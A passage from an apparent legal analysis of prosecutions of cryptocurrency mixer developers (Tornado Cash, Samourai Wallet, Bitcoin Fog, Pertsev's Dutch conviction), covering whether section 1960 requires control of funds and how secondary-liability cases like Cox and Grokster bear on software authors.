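An acquittal for lack of evidence would protect him much better. Under *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977), prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits on counts on which the jury deadlocked, so the laundering and sanctions charges would be over. They could still appeal an acquittal on the section 1960 count, because a higher court could restore the jury's guilty verdict.

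### The retrial

Prosecutors told Failla on 9 March 2026 that they wanted to retry Storm on the two deadlocked counts, and estimated that the retrial would take about three weeks. The defence said it was premature to choose a date before she ruled on the motion. On 24 April she set the retrial for 26 October, subject to her ruling, in an order reproduced by Inner City Press (2026).

On 25 August she moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, still without ruling on the motion. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) adds that Storm's lawyers had pointed her to a new Supreme Court decision protecting the internet provider Cox from liability for its customers' music piracy. If she denies the motion, Storm faces sentencing on the section 1960 count as well as the retrial.

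Storm responded to the new date by accusing the government of a double standard. Court documents show that Chainalysis, which helped prosecutors trace the money, itself ran a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022 to earn fees. This is awkward for prosecutors because Arad had described relayers as part of the group operating Tornado Cash. But it does not clear Storm, because someone who runs a relayer is guilty of this crime only if they know they are helping to move criminal money, and the documents may not show that Chainalysis knew this.

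### Samourai Wallet

The evidence of criminal intent was much stronger against Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, who began developing Samourai Wallet around 2015. Their mixer, Whirlpool, combined users' coins in a single transaction rather than in a shared pool like Tornado Cash's. If five users each wanted to mix 0.05 bitcoin, Samourai's server would arrange a transaction that, ignoring fees, took 0.05 bitcoin from each of them and sent 0.05 to each of five new addresses. Each user's wallet signed only its own part, so Samourai could not take the coins. An onlooker could not tell which new address belonged to which user. Users could then repeat the process with other groups.

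Samourai also sold a feature called Ricochet, which sent a payment through several unnecessary addresses on its way to the recipient. The extra steps made it harder for an exchange to connect the payment with an earlier crime. More than 80,000 bitcoin, worth over $2 billion at the time, passed through the two services, and the founders collected more than $6 million in fees.

In the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service plead guilty* (2025), prosecutors quoted the founders' messages. When someone on Dread, a forum about illegal online markets, asked for a secure way "to clean dirty BTC" and never get caught, Hill recommended Whirlpool as "a much better option" than a competitor. The founders' marketing materials listed "Dark/Grey Market participants" among the expected customers.

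In July 2020, hackers broke into a prominent social media platform, and the founders watched the proceeds move across the blockchain in real time. On Twitter, Rodriguez encouraged the hackers to "feed" the money into Whirlpool. When the hackers chose another mixer, he and Hill said publicly that they were disappointed.

Rodriguez had also described mixing to someone on WhatsApp as "money laundering for bitcoin". That message alone could be a joke or a crude explanation. The others are difficult to explain away, because in them the founders offered their service to people who had said they were criminals or whom everyone knew to be criminals. Rodriguez and Hill went looking for criminal customers, whereas prosecutors' published summary of the Storm trial describes only a man who knew about crimes and carried on.

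Both men pleaded guilty on 30 July 2025 to conspiring to run a business that they knew transmitted the proceeds of crime. The indictment had also charged them with conspiring to launder money, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The plea limited each man's sentence to five years. Defendants facing that choice have good reason to give up even a promising legal argument, such as that a wallet whose users hold their own keys does not transmit money.

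In November 2025 Judge Denise Cote sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four, and fined each of them $250,000. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025) explains that they also agreed to forfeit $237,832,360.55, the total criminal proceeds that investigators could trace through the service. The government accepted $6,367,139.69, the fees Samourai had earned, as full payment.

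The $237 million is about 12 percent of the $2 billion that Samourai handled, close to the share that Klein conceded for Tornado Cash, so the proportion of criminal money does little to distinguish the two cases. The biggest difference is how the founders behaved towards criminals. The second is how much control they had over the mixer, because Whirlpool depended on a server that Samourai ran.

### Bitcoin Fog

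Bitcoin Fog was a much simpler case. Roman Sterlingov, a citizen of Russia and Sweden, ran the custodial mixer from 2011 until his arrest in 2021. He held customers' coins in a common pool, charged a fee and could have refused any customer.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison* quotes an advertisement offering the service to people with "real problems for the law". Bitcoin Fog moved more than 1.2 million bitcoin, worth nearly $400 million at the time. Prosecutors said most of it came from illegal online markets. They traced direct transfers of about 487,000 bitcoin from those markets, about 40 percent of the total, so their claim must also rely on money that arrived indirectly.

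In March 2024 a jury in Washington, D.C., convicted Sterlingov of conspiring to launder money, running an unlicensed money transmitting business and violating the District's own licensing law. It also convicted him of laundering money in a sting, which means he handled funds presented to him as criminal proceeds. The judge sentenced him to 150 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $395 million, roughly the value of everything the mixer had moved.

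The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Sterlingov's conviction in September 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found prosecutors had brought the case in a proper district and had reliable forensic evidence linking him to the mixer. Neither finding helps a court decide whether someone who writes non-custodial software transmits money.

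### How the cases compare

Only the Bitcoin Fog ruling is binding precedent, and it binds only the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and later panels of the same appeals court. The Samourai developers pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide a disputed question about what the law covers. A jury convicted Storm, but its verdict does not bind judges in other cases.

| | Tornado Cash (Storm) | Samourai Wallet (Rodriguez and Hill) | Bitcoin Fog (Sterlingov) |
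|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | No control over the pools after 2020; prosecutors relied on the front end, the relayer list and continued development | Ran the server that arranged the mixing; users kept their own keys | Held customers' money and ran the whole service |
| **Income** | More than $12 million cashed out by the founders, according to prosecutors; the defence denied that Storm profited from criminal use | More than $6 million in fees | Millions of dollars in commissions |
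| **Knowledge shown** | Continued after the FBI blamed the Lazarus Group for the Ronin theft | Recommended the mixer for "dirty" bitcoin and invited hackers to use it | Advertised to people in trouble with the law |
| **Result** | Guilty of the section 1960 conspiracy; no verdict on laundering or sanctions; motion for acquittal undecided in August 2026 | Guilty of the section 1960 conspiracy; five and four years in prison | Guilty of laundering and unlicensed money transmission; 150 months in prison |
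| **How it was reached** | Jury verdict | Guilty pleas | Jury verdict, upheld on appeal |
| **Binding on other courts?** | No | No | Yes, within the D.C. Circuit, on the points the appeals court decided |

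## Must a money transmitter control the money?

No appeals court has decided whether a business must control money to transmit it. Judge Failla, who presided over Storm's trial, ruled in 2024 that it does not have to. For years, FinCEN had told software developers nearly the opposite. Storm's conviction depends on the answer, because after 2020 neither he nor anyone else at Tornado Cash could move the money in the pools. If a transmitter must be able to move the money, Storm's knowledge that thieves used the pools would not make him guilty of this crime.

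### The three branches of section 1960

Section 1960 punishes anyone who "knowingly conducts, controls, manages, supervises, directs, or owns" an unlicensed money transmitting business (Justia, *2022 US Code*, 2022). A business counts as unlicensed if it meets any one of three conditions, which differ in what the defendant must know.

The licensing branch covers businesses that operate without a licence in a state where that is a crime. It applies "whether or not the defendant knew" that the business needed a licence. The registration branch covers businesses that have not registered with FinCEN. Congress did not specify what the defendant must know under this branch, and courts have generally required only that he knew he was running the business, not that he knew it had to register.

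The criminal-funds branch covers businesses that move money that the defendant knows came from a crime, or that is meant to support one. Prosecutors sometimes argue that a defendant who deliberately avoided finding out should count as knowing. They asked for a jury instruction to that effect in the Bitcoin Fog case, according to *Opening Brief of Appellant Michael Lewellen* (Norris, Wenthold and colleagues, 2026), written for a developer who is suing the government. Despite the name of the crime, a licence is no defence under this branch, so a licensed remittance firm that knowingly wires a drug dealer's profits is guilty too.

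Under the version of the law in Justia's *1994 US Code* (1994), prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew the business was illegal. Congress dropped that requirement and added the criminal-funds branch in the Patriot Act, weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Storm's jury convicted him under the criminal-funds branch alone, because prosecutors had withdrawn the registration allegation before trial. But every branch applies only to a "money transmitting business". Norris and colleagues point out that prosecutors in the Samourai case accepted that they had to prove "money transmitting", as section 1960 defines it, even under the criminal-funds branch. The definition, as reproduced by PolicyRisk, includes "transferring funds on behalf of the public by any and all means" and lists wire, cheque, draft, fax and courier as examples.

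### The custody reading

Supporters of the custody reading rely heavily on FinCEN, whose regulations describe a money transmitter as someone who accepts value from one person and transmits it to another person or place. In 2014 FinCEN ruled that producing and distributing software "in and of itself" is neither acceptance nor transmission.

FinCEN issued more detailed guidance on cryptocurrency businesses in May 2019. It said that whether a wallet provider is a transmitter depends on who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the provider has "total independent control" over the money. A company that stores customers' coins and can send them anywhere is therefore a transmitter, while one that supplies a wallet whose users hold their own keys is not.

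The same guidance separately covers anonymising tools. Someone who takes in customers' cryptocurrency and sends it on in a way that hides its source is a money transmitter. Supplying only the anonymising software does not make someone a transmitter. FinCEN reasoned that a supplier of tools is engaged in trade, not money transmission.

FinCEN staff seem to have read the guidance this way. A May 2025 filing in the Samourai case disclosed that senior FinCEN representatives had told prosecutors that the wallet would not count as a money services business (the category that includes money transmitters), because Samourai did not take "custody" of the cryptocurrency. Prosecutors charged its founders anyway. These were informal opinions, not an agency ruling, but they came from people whose job was to apply the guidance. The Blockchain Association (2025), an industry group, argued in a brief supporting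 the founders that prosecutors had contradicted FinCEN without warning the public, violating the constitutional right to fair notice of what the law forbids.

The guidance helps Storm less than it appears to. FinCEN used the phrase "total independent control" when discussing wallets, but not when discussing mixers. It also wrote that the owners or operators of a decentralised application can be money transmitters if the application accepts and transmits value, so running it on a blockchain does not exempt them.

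A bigger difficulty is that the guidance interprets the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind the registration branch. The criminal-funds branch instead depends on section 1960's own definition, which does not contain the word "accept". Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* concedes this. Coin Center had filed a brief supporting Storm, but it thought the criminal-funds charge might survive even if the registration charge should not. Norris and colleagues treat the two definitions as equivalent.

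The custody reading therefore helps Storm only if it applies to section 1960 itself. Norris and colleagues argue that nobody "transfers" a thing by making the tool someone else uses to move it. *United States v. Velastegui* (1999), a decision of the Second Circuit, the appeals court above Failla, gives them some support. The court described a money transmitting business as one that receives money from a customer and then, for a fee, sends it to a recipient. But it was describing an ordinary remittance agent and did not have to consider whether a business could transmit money without receiving it.

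### The prosecutors' reading and the 2024 ruling

In his motion to dismiss the charges, Storm argued that users kept total independent control of their money and that Tornado Cash charged no fee for transmitting it, according to DLA Piper. Prosecutors opposed the motion in April 2024. In a passage quoted in Protos' *Judge rules crypto protocols can be money transmitters without control*, they argued that Congress could have written a control requirement into the statute but did not. They added that things can transfer what they do not control, as a USB cable transfers data and a frying pan transfers heat. That comparison helps the defence at least as much, because few people would say that the pan's manufacturer transfers heat.

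Failla ruled for the government in a telephone conference on 26 September 2024. She held that "control is not a necessary requirement" of the crime, according to the transcript quoted by Norris and colleagues. By their account, it was enough that Storm had allegedly created the software and an optional interface, paid for and controlled that interface, and marketed the product, perhaps sometimes receiving payment when people used it. The Block's *Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm to face trial* reports that she did not think Tornado Cash was "meaningfully different" from other money transmitting businesses.

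At that stage she had to assume the indictment's allegations were true. CoinDesk (2024) quotes her as saying that she could not simply accept Storm's account that he was "being prosecuted merely for writing code", and that jurors who accepted it would acquit him. So her ruling allows a jury to convict someone who publishes code and builds a business around it, even if he never controls the money, but it does not make publishing code a crime by itself.

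Coin Center mainly criticizes Failla for interpreting the wrong text. The Bank Secrecy Act requires no one to register until Treasury regulations identify who must, so Coin Center thinks she should have asked whether the regulations require control. It also complains that she relied on the regulations instead of the statute for the sanctions charge, and that both choices hurt Storm. The criticism is a good one on registration, but it now helps Storm much less because prosecutors dropped that allegation and the jury convicted him under the branch that does not depend on the regulations.

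Storm asked Failla to reconsider after *Van Loon*, the appeals court decision against the sanctions on Tornado Cash. His lawyers argued that if nobody controlled the pools, nobody could have transmitted the money in them. Prosecutors replied, in a filing quoted by The Rage, that the business had "many connected pieces" besides the pools, such as the website. They had a point, since a company can run boat trips for profit on a river that nobody owns. But *Van Loon* does support Storm's factual claim that no one at Tornado Cash could move a user's deposit, though his case still went to trial.

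Earlier rulings on cryptocurrency do not settle whether a money transmitter must control the money, because the businesses in those cases held their customers' money. The mixer Helix, for example, had to hold users' bitcoin to send it on and disguise its source. Its operator argued that he only gave users their own bitcoin back, but the judge in *United States v. Harmon* rejected this in 2020. *U.S. Federal Court Rules That Bitcoin Is Money* (Zaslowsky, 2020) explains that the judge did so because Helix received bitcoin in order to send it to another person or place and so hide where it came from.

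### Couriers, wallet makers and internet providers

The phrase "by any and all means" supports prosecutors less than it first appears to, because it describes how money moves, not who moves it. A law on delivering parcels "by any and all means" would apply to a firm that delivers by drone, but not obviously to the company that made the drone.

A courier who carries customers' cash is a transmitter on either reading, because Congress named couriers and a courier has custody of the cash. The other methods on the list also fit the custody reading, including fax, because a remittance agent takes the customer's cash before faxing a partner elsewhere to pay the recipient. Hawalas, informal networks that move value between brokers, work in much the same way. *One-hour Money Laundering*, a law journal article, counts hawalas and PayPal among the businesses that section 1960 covers, and both would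 still be covered if a court required custody.

Wallet makers are a harder case for prosecutors. Many of them publish an app, run and advertise a website, and earn a fee when users trade, which are roughly the facts Failla thought sufficient. But FinCEN said that such firms are not money transmitters as long as users hold their own keys. If Failla's reading is right, the makers of ordinary wallets may have needed to register, and most of the industry has relied on incorrect guidance from FinCEN.

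An internet provider also helps move cryptocurrency, because it carries customers' payment instructions. FinCEN's regulations exempt companies that merely provide communications or network access to a transmitter. Section 1960's definition has no such exemption, so under the criminal-funds branch prosecutors need another reason to exclude internet providers. They could argue that a provider sells data connections, not money transfers. That argument is sensible, but it would not exclude the wallet maker, whose product exists to move money.

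Under a possible middle reading, a transmitter need not hold the money but must carry out some part of the transfer. Tornado Cash's relayers would probably qualify as transmitters, since they submit users' withdrawals for a fee, but someone who only wrote the software would not. Storm might still be guilty on this reading if he conspired with the relayers.

The law's purpose supports arguments on both sides. Registration exists so that the Treasury can get information from businesses about their customers, and registering someone who has no such information achieves little. Prosecutors can reply that a developer should not be able to escape the duty by designing a service so that he learns nothing. Congress wrote the criminal-funds branch instead to stop people from moving money they know is tied to crime, and for that purpose it hardly matters who holds the keys. But the money laundering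 statutes already cover those who knowingly help criminals hide money, and they require more proof of intent. The jury could not agree that Storm had conspired to break those statutes, and a broad reading of section 1960 let prosecutors convict him without the additional proof of intent.

The wording alone favours the defence's argument that a transmitter must at least take part in the transfer. It is less clear that a transmitter must have total control, a phrase that comes from FinCEN and does not appear in section 1960.

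### One payment tool in three designs

Suppose a programmer named Mina writes a tool that clients use to pay freelancers in ether. She runs the website, advertises it and keeps 1 percent of each payment. Tom uses the tool to pay Ana 1 ether.

In one version, Mina holds the keys. Tom sends 1 ether to her address, and she sends 0.99 on to Ana. She could keep the whole ether instead.

Mina could instead hold one of two keys that are both needed to move the money, so that she can block a payment but cannot make one alone. Tom places his ether at an address that requires his signature and hers. When he orders the payment, her server checks it for signs of fraud and, if it finds none, adds the second signature.

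Or Mina could hold no key at all. Tom's own wallet sends the ether to an immutable smart contract, which passes 0.99 to Ana and 0.01 to Mina. Mina can't stop the payment or change where it goes.

| Design | Custody reading | Prosecutors' reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Mina holds the keys** | Transmitter | Transmitter |
| **Mina holds one of two keys** | Not a transmitter; FinCEN's 2019 guidance exempts providers who only add a second signature | Very likely a transmitter, because her server takes part in every payment |
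| **Mina holds no key** | Not a transmitter | Probably a transmitter while she runs the website and collects fees; probably not if she only publishes the code |

If Mina is a transmitter, she must register with FinCEN and will need licences in most states. She also commits a crime if she learns that Tom's ether is stolen and keeps handling his payments. If she is not a transmitter, section 1960 does not apply to her business even if she knowingly handles stolen ether, though prosecutors could still charge her with laundering if she meant to help him. Under the reading that a transmitter must carry out part of the transfer, she would count as one when she adds the second signature, but not when she holds no key.

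### Michael Lewellen's suit

Michael Lewellen, a programmer in Texas, has written software much like Mina's version without keys, and tried to find out whether it was legal before releasing it. His program, Pharos, is for crowdfunding. Someone who wants to raise 50 ether by 1 June would open a campaign, and an immutable smart contract would hold the contributions until then. If the campaign reached its target, the contract would pay the recipient and send Lewellen a fee. If not, it would refund the contributors. Pharos would also hide contributors' addresses from the public.

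Lewellen says that he could not comply with FinCEN's rules if he registered, because he could not find out who the contributors were. But besides publishing the code, he would pay for a website, market Pharos and collect regular fees, which makes his plan resemble the business that Failla described in her ruling.

In January 2025 he sued the attorney general in federal court in Fort Worth, asking for a declaration that his business would be lawful and an order barring his prosecution. The government asked Judge Reed O'Connor to dismiss the case. It told the judge that it "cannot disclaim an intent to prosecute" because it knew too little about Pharos.

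O'Connor dismissed the suit on 25 March 2026 without deciding what section 1960 means. He held that Lewellen lacked standing, the stake in a dispute that a person needs to sue. Someone who challenges a law before breaking it must show a substantial threat that the government will enforce it against him. Although Lewellen's tool was similar to those in the Storm and Samourai cases, O'Connor wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Opinion & Order* (2026) that the "core conduct" in those cases was money laundering, whereas Lewellen wanted to run a business and had disclaimed any knowing transfer of criminal funds. O'Connor also cited an April 2025 memo in which the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers and wallets for what their users do.

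The distinction is a reasonable way to predict whom prosecutors will pursue, but it has no basis in the registration branch, which does not mention laundering. Prosecutors originally charged both Storm and the Samourai founders under that branch. If they charged Lewellen too, he could hardly claim ignorance, since he has told a court that he knows how they read the law and does not intend to register. The memo is also weak evidence of the risk he faced when he sued, because the department issued it three months later. O'Connor acknowledged the dates but thought the memo matched his reasons for finding no credible threat at the outset.

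Lewellen appealed to the Fifth Circuit in April 2026, and his lawyers filed their opening brief on 1 July. They argue that the government's refusal to rule out a prosecution gives him standing, even if no earlier case had the same facts. They have not asked the appeals court to decide whether a transmitter must control the money. If Lewellen wins, the case would go back to O'Connor, who would have to deal with the government's other objections before answering that question.

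## When does knowing about misuse make a software author responsible?

In the United States, software authors are usually not responsible for misuse merely because they know about it. Civil claimants must also show something else, such as encouragement, and prosecutors who charge a conspiracy must prove an agreement. A Dutch court required less in May 2024, when it sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for laundering money through Tornado Cash. The judges held that it was enough that he knew stolen money was likely to enter the mixer and accepted that risk.

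Knowing about a crime, intending it and agreeing to it are different things. Suppose a man rents out vans. He knows that a few of his thousands of customers will use one in a burglary, but that doesn't mean he wants them to. If he advertises his vans as hard for the police to trace, he may well intend to help burglars. If he plans a burglary with them, he has agreed to it, and he can be guilty of conspiracy even if nobody breaks in.

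### Pertsev and conditional intent

Dutch prosecutors built their case on 36 thefts of cryptocurrency. According to the judgment of the District Court of Oost-Brabant (2024), 535,809 ether (about $1.2 billion) from these thefts passed through Tornado Cash. Prosecutors had counted only publicly reported thefts of more than $5 million. Without those limits, the judges put the total at about $2.2 billion.

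It hardly mattered whether Pertsev controlled the money, the question that divides American lawyers, because under the Dutch statute a person can launder money by concealing its origin or owner without ever possessing it. The judges convicted him even though they accepted that users kept full control of their deposits.

The judges first had to decide who had done the concealing. Pertsev's lawyers said that only the users had. The judges replied that the mixer itself broke the link between deposit and withdrawal, and they held its three founders responsible because they had designed it, managed it and kept developing it. The judges did not excuse the founders for no longer being able to change the pools, since that was "the result of deliberate decisions by the designers", as translated in heise online's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash*.

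In December 2020 the founders had handed decisions about Tornado Cash to holders of its TORN token. The judges gave this little weight, partly because no vote could change the pools. They also found that the founders had kept control in practice. The three founders and two investors received 30 percent of the tokens, few other people voted, and the team sometimes changed Tornado Cash without consulting anyone else.

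The remaining question was Pertsev's state of mind. Laundering in Dutch law requires intent, but the lowest form, conditional intent, covers people who do not want the result. Prosecutors must show that there was a considerable chance of the result, that the defendant knew of that chance, and that he consciously accepted it. Acceptance separates conditional intent from carelessness. In a well-known 1996 case, the Dutch Supreme Court doubted that a drunk driver who caused a fatal head-on collision while overtaking had accepted that risk, because he had broken off earlier attempts to overtake and a collision could have killed him too.

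The judges found a considerable chance from the beginning that criminals would use the tool to launder money. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, had reported in 2014 that criminals used mixers. The Dutch financial intelligence unit had treated mixer use as a sign of laundering since 2017. The tool hid the source of money so well that it was bound to attract thieves, and thieves did use it.

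To show that Pertsev knew this, the judges cited group chats in which he and others discussed thefts and stolen ether arriving in the pools. The founders learned of the Ronin theft on 29 March 2022, and almost $450 million of the proceeds passed through Tornado Cash between 5 April and 19 May. Investigators also found messages on Pertsev's phone in which police forces and private individuals asked for help with stolen ether.

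The judges inferred acceptance from what he did next. He kept working on the mixer until his arrest in August 2022, and nearly every feature the team added made users harder to trace. The founders also had a standard reply telling victims that the team could do nothing.

Pertsev's lawyers offered evidence that he had not accepted the misuse. In June 2020 the team had added a tool that let users prove where their withdrawn money came from, but a thief could choose not to use it. The front end also screened out sanctioned addresses, but Pertsev admitted he had known in advance that this would not stop hackers. He also said lawyers had advised the founders that they had no legal duty to carry out compliance checks. The judges thought this irrelevant, since a person with no duty to check customers still has a duty not to launder money.

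Developers may find this discouraging, because Pertsev's weak safeguards helped him no more than having none would have. The judges thought that, even without control of the pools, he could have stopped promoting the mixer or told the authorities what was happening, though neither step would have stopped a determined thief from using it.

### Objections and the appeal

Two days after the verdict, Judith de Boer, a Dutch lawyer who now represents Pertsev in his appeal, criticised it in *Tornado Cash: The developer as co-perpetrator of money laundering* (2024). She objected that the judges had treated software as a culprit, though only people and legal entities can commit crimes. The driver causes an accident, she wrote, not the car. She thought the judges resorted to this reasoning because Dutch law counts people as co-perpetrators only if they collaborate closely and consciously, and Pertsev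 had no contact with the thieves.

The appeal judges could fix this part of the reasoning quite easily by holding that the founders concealed the money themselves, using the pools, much as a person who sets a trap is responsible for the injuries it causes. They would not need to find that the founders had any contact with the thieves, because the collaboration that the trial judges found was among the founders.

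De Boer's point about timing is stronger. A defendant must have the required intent when he acts, and she complained that the judges had not matched what Pertsev knew to what he was doing when each sum arrived. By the time he heard about Ronin, nobody had been able to alter the pools for almost two years. The best answer to her complaint is his later work on the relayer software, of which he was the most active developer. The judges found that the thieves had used relayers to withdraw the money in the Ronin theft and one other. For the remaining 34 thefts, it is less clear how anything he did after learning of the crime helped to hide the money.

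Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison* quotes another critic, Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, as saying that, on the Dutch view, "you can be criminally responsible merely for inventing a crypto system". This overstates the ruling, since the judges relied on three years of development after the launch. But they also held that criminal use was foreseeable from the start, which would count even against an inventor who stopped work right after the launch.

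Foundation's *Tornado Cash Developer Convicted* (2024), a post by a bitcoin wallet company, asks whether the developers of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, would be liable too. They know that some of their users are criminals. The laundering statute probably would not apply to them, because Tor carries data, not stolen property. But the judges faulted Tornado Cash for combining maximum anonymity with few means of investigation, and Tor has the same combination.

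Pertsev left custody in February 2025 to prepare his appeal. In *Alexey Pertsev’s lawyer says ‘decentralised nature’ of Tornado Cash should reverse his conviction*, de Boer told DL News that European law protects financial privacy and that the trial court had misapplied the law. By mid-2026 the Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch had not set a hearing date. At a conference described in DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, the moderator of a panel with de Boer hoped the hearing would take place in 2027.

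### From video recorders to internet providers

American courts have been deciding for forty years when the supplier of a tool is liable for what its users do, mostly in civil copyright cases. The latest is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), in which the justices also reviewed the earlier cases.

The line of cases begins with the Betamax, Sony's home video recorder. Film and television companies sued Sony because people used it to copy their programmes. A lower court held Sony liable after finding that infringement was the machine's major use, or at least its most conspicuous one. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1984, holding that selling a product does not make the seller liable if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was one such use. The test concerns what a product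 can do, so a supplier is not liable merely because most users infringe.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), copyright owners sued two companies whose software let strangers swap music and films. The software had lawful uses, so the Betamax case might have protected the companies. The Supreme Court held that a jury could still find them liable because they had encouraged people to infringe. They had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, and their income grew as people used the software more.

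The companies had also done nothing to filter out infringing files. The justices treated this as further evidence of their intent, but said that failing to prevent infringement was not enough by itself. For mixer developers, a missing safeguard may therefore support a case that other evidence has already made, but cannot replace that evidence.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued several social media companies, alleging that the group had recruited and raised funds on their platforms. The companies knew that the group used their services, and their algorithms recommended its posts to other users. The Supreme Court held that aiding a wrong requires consciously and culpably taking part in it to help it succeed. The companies had not given the group special treatment, and the connection between their algorithms and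 the attack was too remote to make them liable.

Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, the Mexican government sued American gun makers over guns that reached drug cartels. The justices had little doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the makers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the makers assisted. The makers sold to dealers through independent distributors and treated law-breaking dealers no differently from the rest. The justices held that a claimant who makes such a general accusation must show "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance".

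Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had much more specific information. Sony Music and other copyright owners hired a firm to trace illegal file sharing to individual connections, and the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period. It cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion.

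In March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is responsible for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service that way. A claimant can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement through specific acts or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Neither was true of Cox, since the company had discouraged piracy and people use the internet for many lawful things.

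Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have discarded a test that appeals courts had applied for over fifty years. Under that test, anyone who knew of infringement and materially contributed to it was liable.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the new rule too narrow. The rule would protect an internet provider that sells a connection to a man who explains that his last provider cut him off for piracy. She would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, which sometimes lets a court infer intent from near-certain knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody may have intended to help, even if he did not want anyone to be shot. Under her approach, Cox was not liable only because each notice identified a connection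 and not the person using it, who might have been a lodger or a neighbour.

### The Uniswap suit

Three weeks before *Cox*, Judge Failla, who is also Storm's judge, applied similar reasoning to software that runs on a blockchain. Uniswap is an exchange made of smart contracts, and anyone can list a new token on it. In what traders call a rug pull, a swindler might create a token and put a million of them in a pool with 10 ether of his own. Buyers add another 40 ether and take tokens out. He then withdraws everything that remains in the pool, including the buyers' 40 ether, and they are left with tokens that nobody wants.

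People who had lost money in rug pulls and similar frauds could not find the swindlers, so they sued Uniswap Labs, which developed the exchange, and its chief executive. Failla dismissed the suit in August 2023, writing that the users had "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant" (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2023). In February 2025 the Second Circuit agreed with her about the federal securities claims but told her to consider the state-law claims. She dismissed those for good on 2 March 2026.

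National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026) explains the judge's reasoning on the claim that Uniswap aided fraud. The users had to show that Uniswap actually knew of the frauds and gave substantial help. Their complaints to the company did not show this knowledge because they made them only after losing their money. General warnings about scams did not show it either, because they did not mention the tokens in question.

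In considering whether Uniswap had substantially helped the fraud, Failla compared it to a bank whose customer launders money and to WhatsApp when a drug dealer uses it to arrange a sale. Failing to act counts as help only if the defendant meant it to assist the fraud, or consciously and recklessly ignored a duty to act. Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026) points out that Failla, like the justices in *Taamneh*, distinguished supplying generally available infrastructure from taking part in someone else's wrong.

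The users also argued that Uniswap had profited unjustly. They said its designers had built in a way to charge fees, but the users did not allege that Uniswap collected any during the period covered by the suit, according to Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims Against Creators*.

The Uniswap ruling helps Storm less than it seems to, because a rug pull is over by the time a victim complains, while laundering starts after the theft. A complaint about a rug pull therefore cannot show that the developer knowingly helped with it. But Storm and his colleagues could read about the Ronin theft and then watch the proceeds arrive for weeks. That gave them the specific, timely knowledge that Uniswap's users could not prove Uniswap had, though it did not give them the power to refuse the deposits.

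### The letters about *Cox*

On 2 April 2026 Storm's lawyers wrote to Failla that *Cox* supported his motion for acquittal. According to AMBCrypto's *DOJ rejects Roman Storm defense, says Supreme Court precedent does not apply*, they argued that Tornado Cash had legitimate uses, and that the Supreme Court had now confirmed that "mere knowledge" of misuse does not prove that a provider intended it.

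Prosecutors replied on 7 April that *Cox* concerned civil copyright liability and that its facts were completely different. The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026) quotes their argument that Storm and his colleagues made over 250 changes to Tornado Cash's infrastructure while rejecting "feasible measures to curb criminality". They contrasted this with Cox's system for handling infringement, which they called 98 percent effective. Bitcoinist's *US Prosecutors Reject Tornado Cash Founder’s Defense Amid Push For October Retrial* reports their claim that Storm adopted safeguards to distract law enforcement and that he himself described them as "easy to bypass".

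The comparison with Cox's safeguards is weaker than prosecutors suggest. The 98 percent figure comes from Cox, and the copyright owners disputed the company's account of its efforts. More importantly, Thomas did not make good safeguards a condition of avoiding liability. He cited Cox's warnings as a sign that it had not encouraged piracy, and held that failing to cut off known infringers was not enough to make Cox liable. Sotomayor complained that Cox could now abandon its warnings. Prosecutors cannot distinguish Storm's case from Cox's merely by showing that Storm did less.

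Their evidence matters more if it shows what Storm wanted. A sham safeguard meant to mislead the police suggests that a developer hoped criminals would keep using the software, although the developer may instead have feared being blamed for them. The 250 changes show that Storm kept working on the code after publishing it. They do not show that he made the changes for thieves, a gap that Failla raised at the hearing two days later.

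### From copyright to conspiracy

Prosecutors have a stronger argument when they say that *Cox* interprets a different law. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. Judges created that rule, and Thomas was unwilling to extend it beyond what they had already recognised. But Congress wrote aiding and conspiracy into the criminal code, so a judge in a criminal case lacks Thomas's main reason for limiting liability to encouragement and tools with no substantial lawful use.

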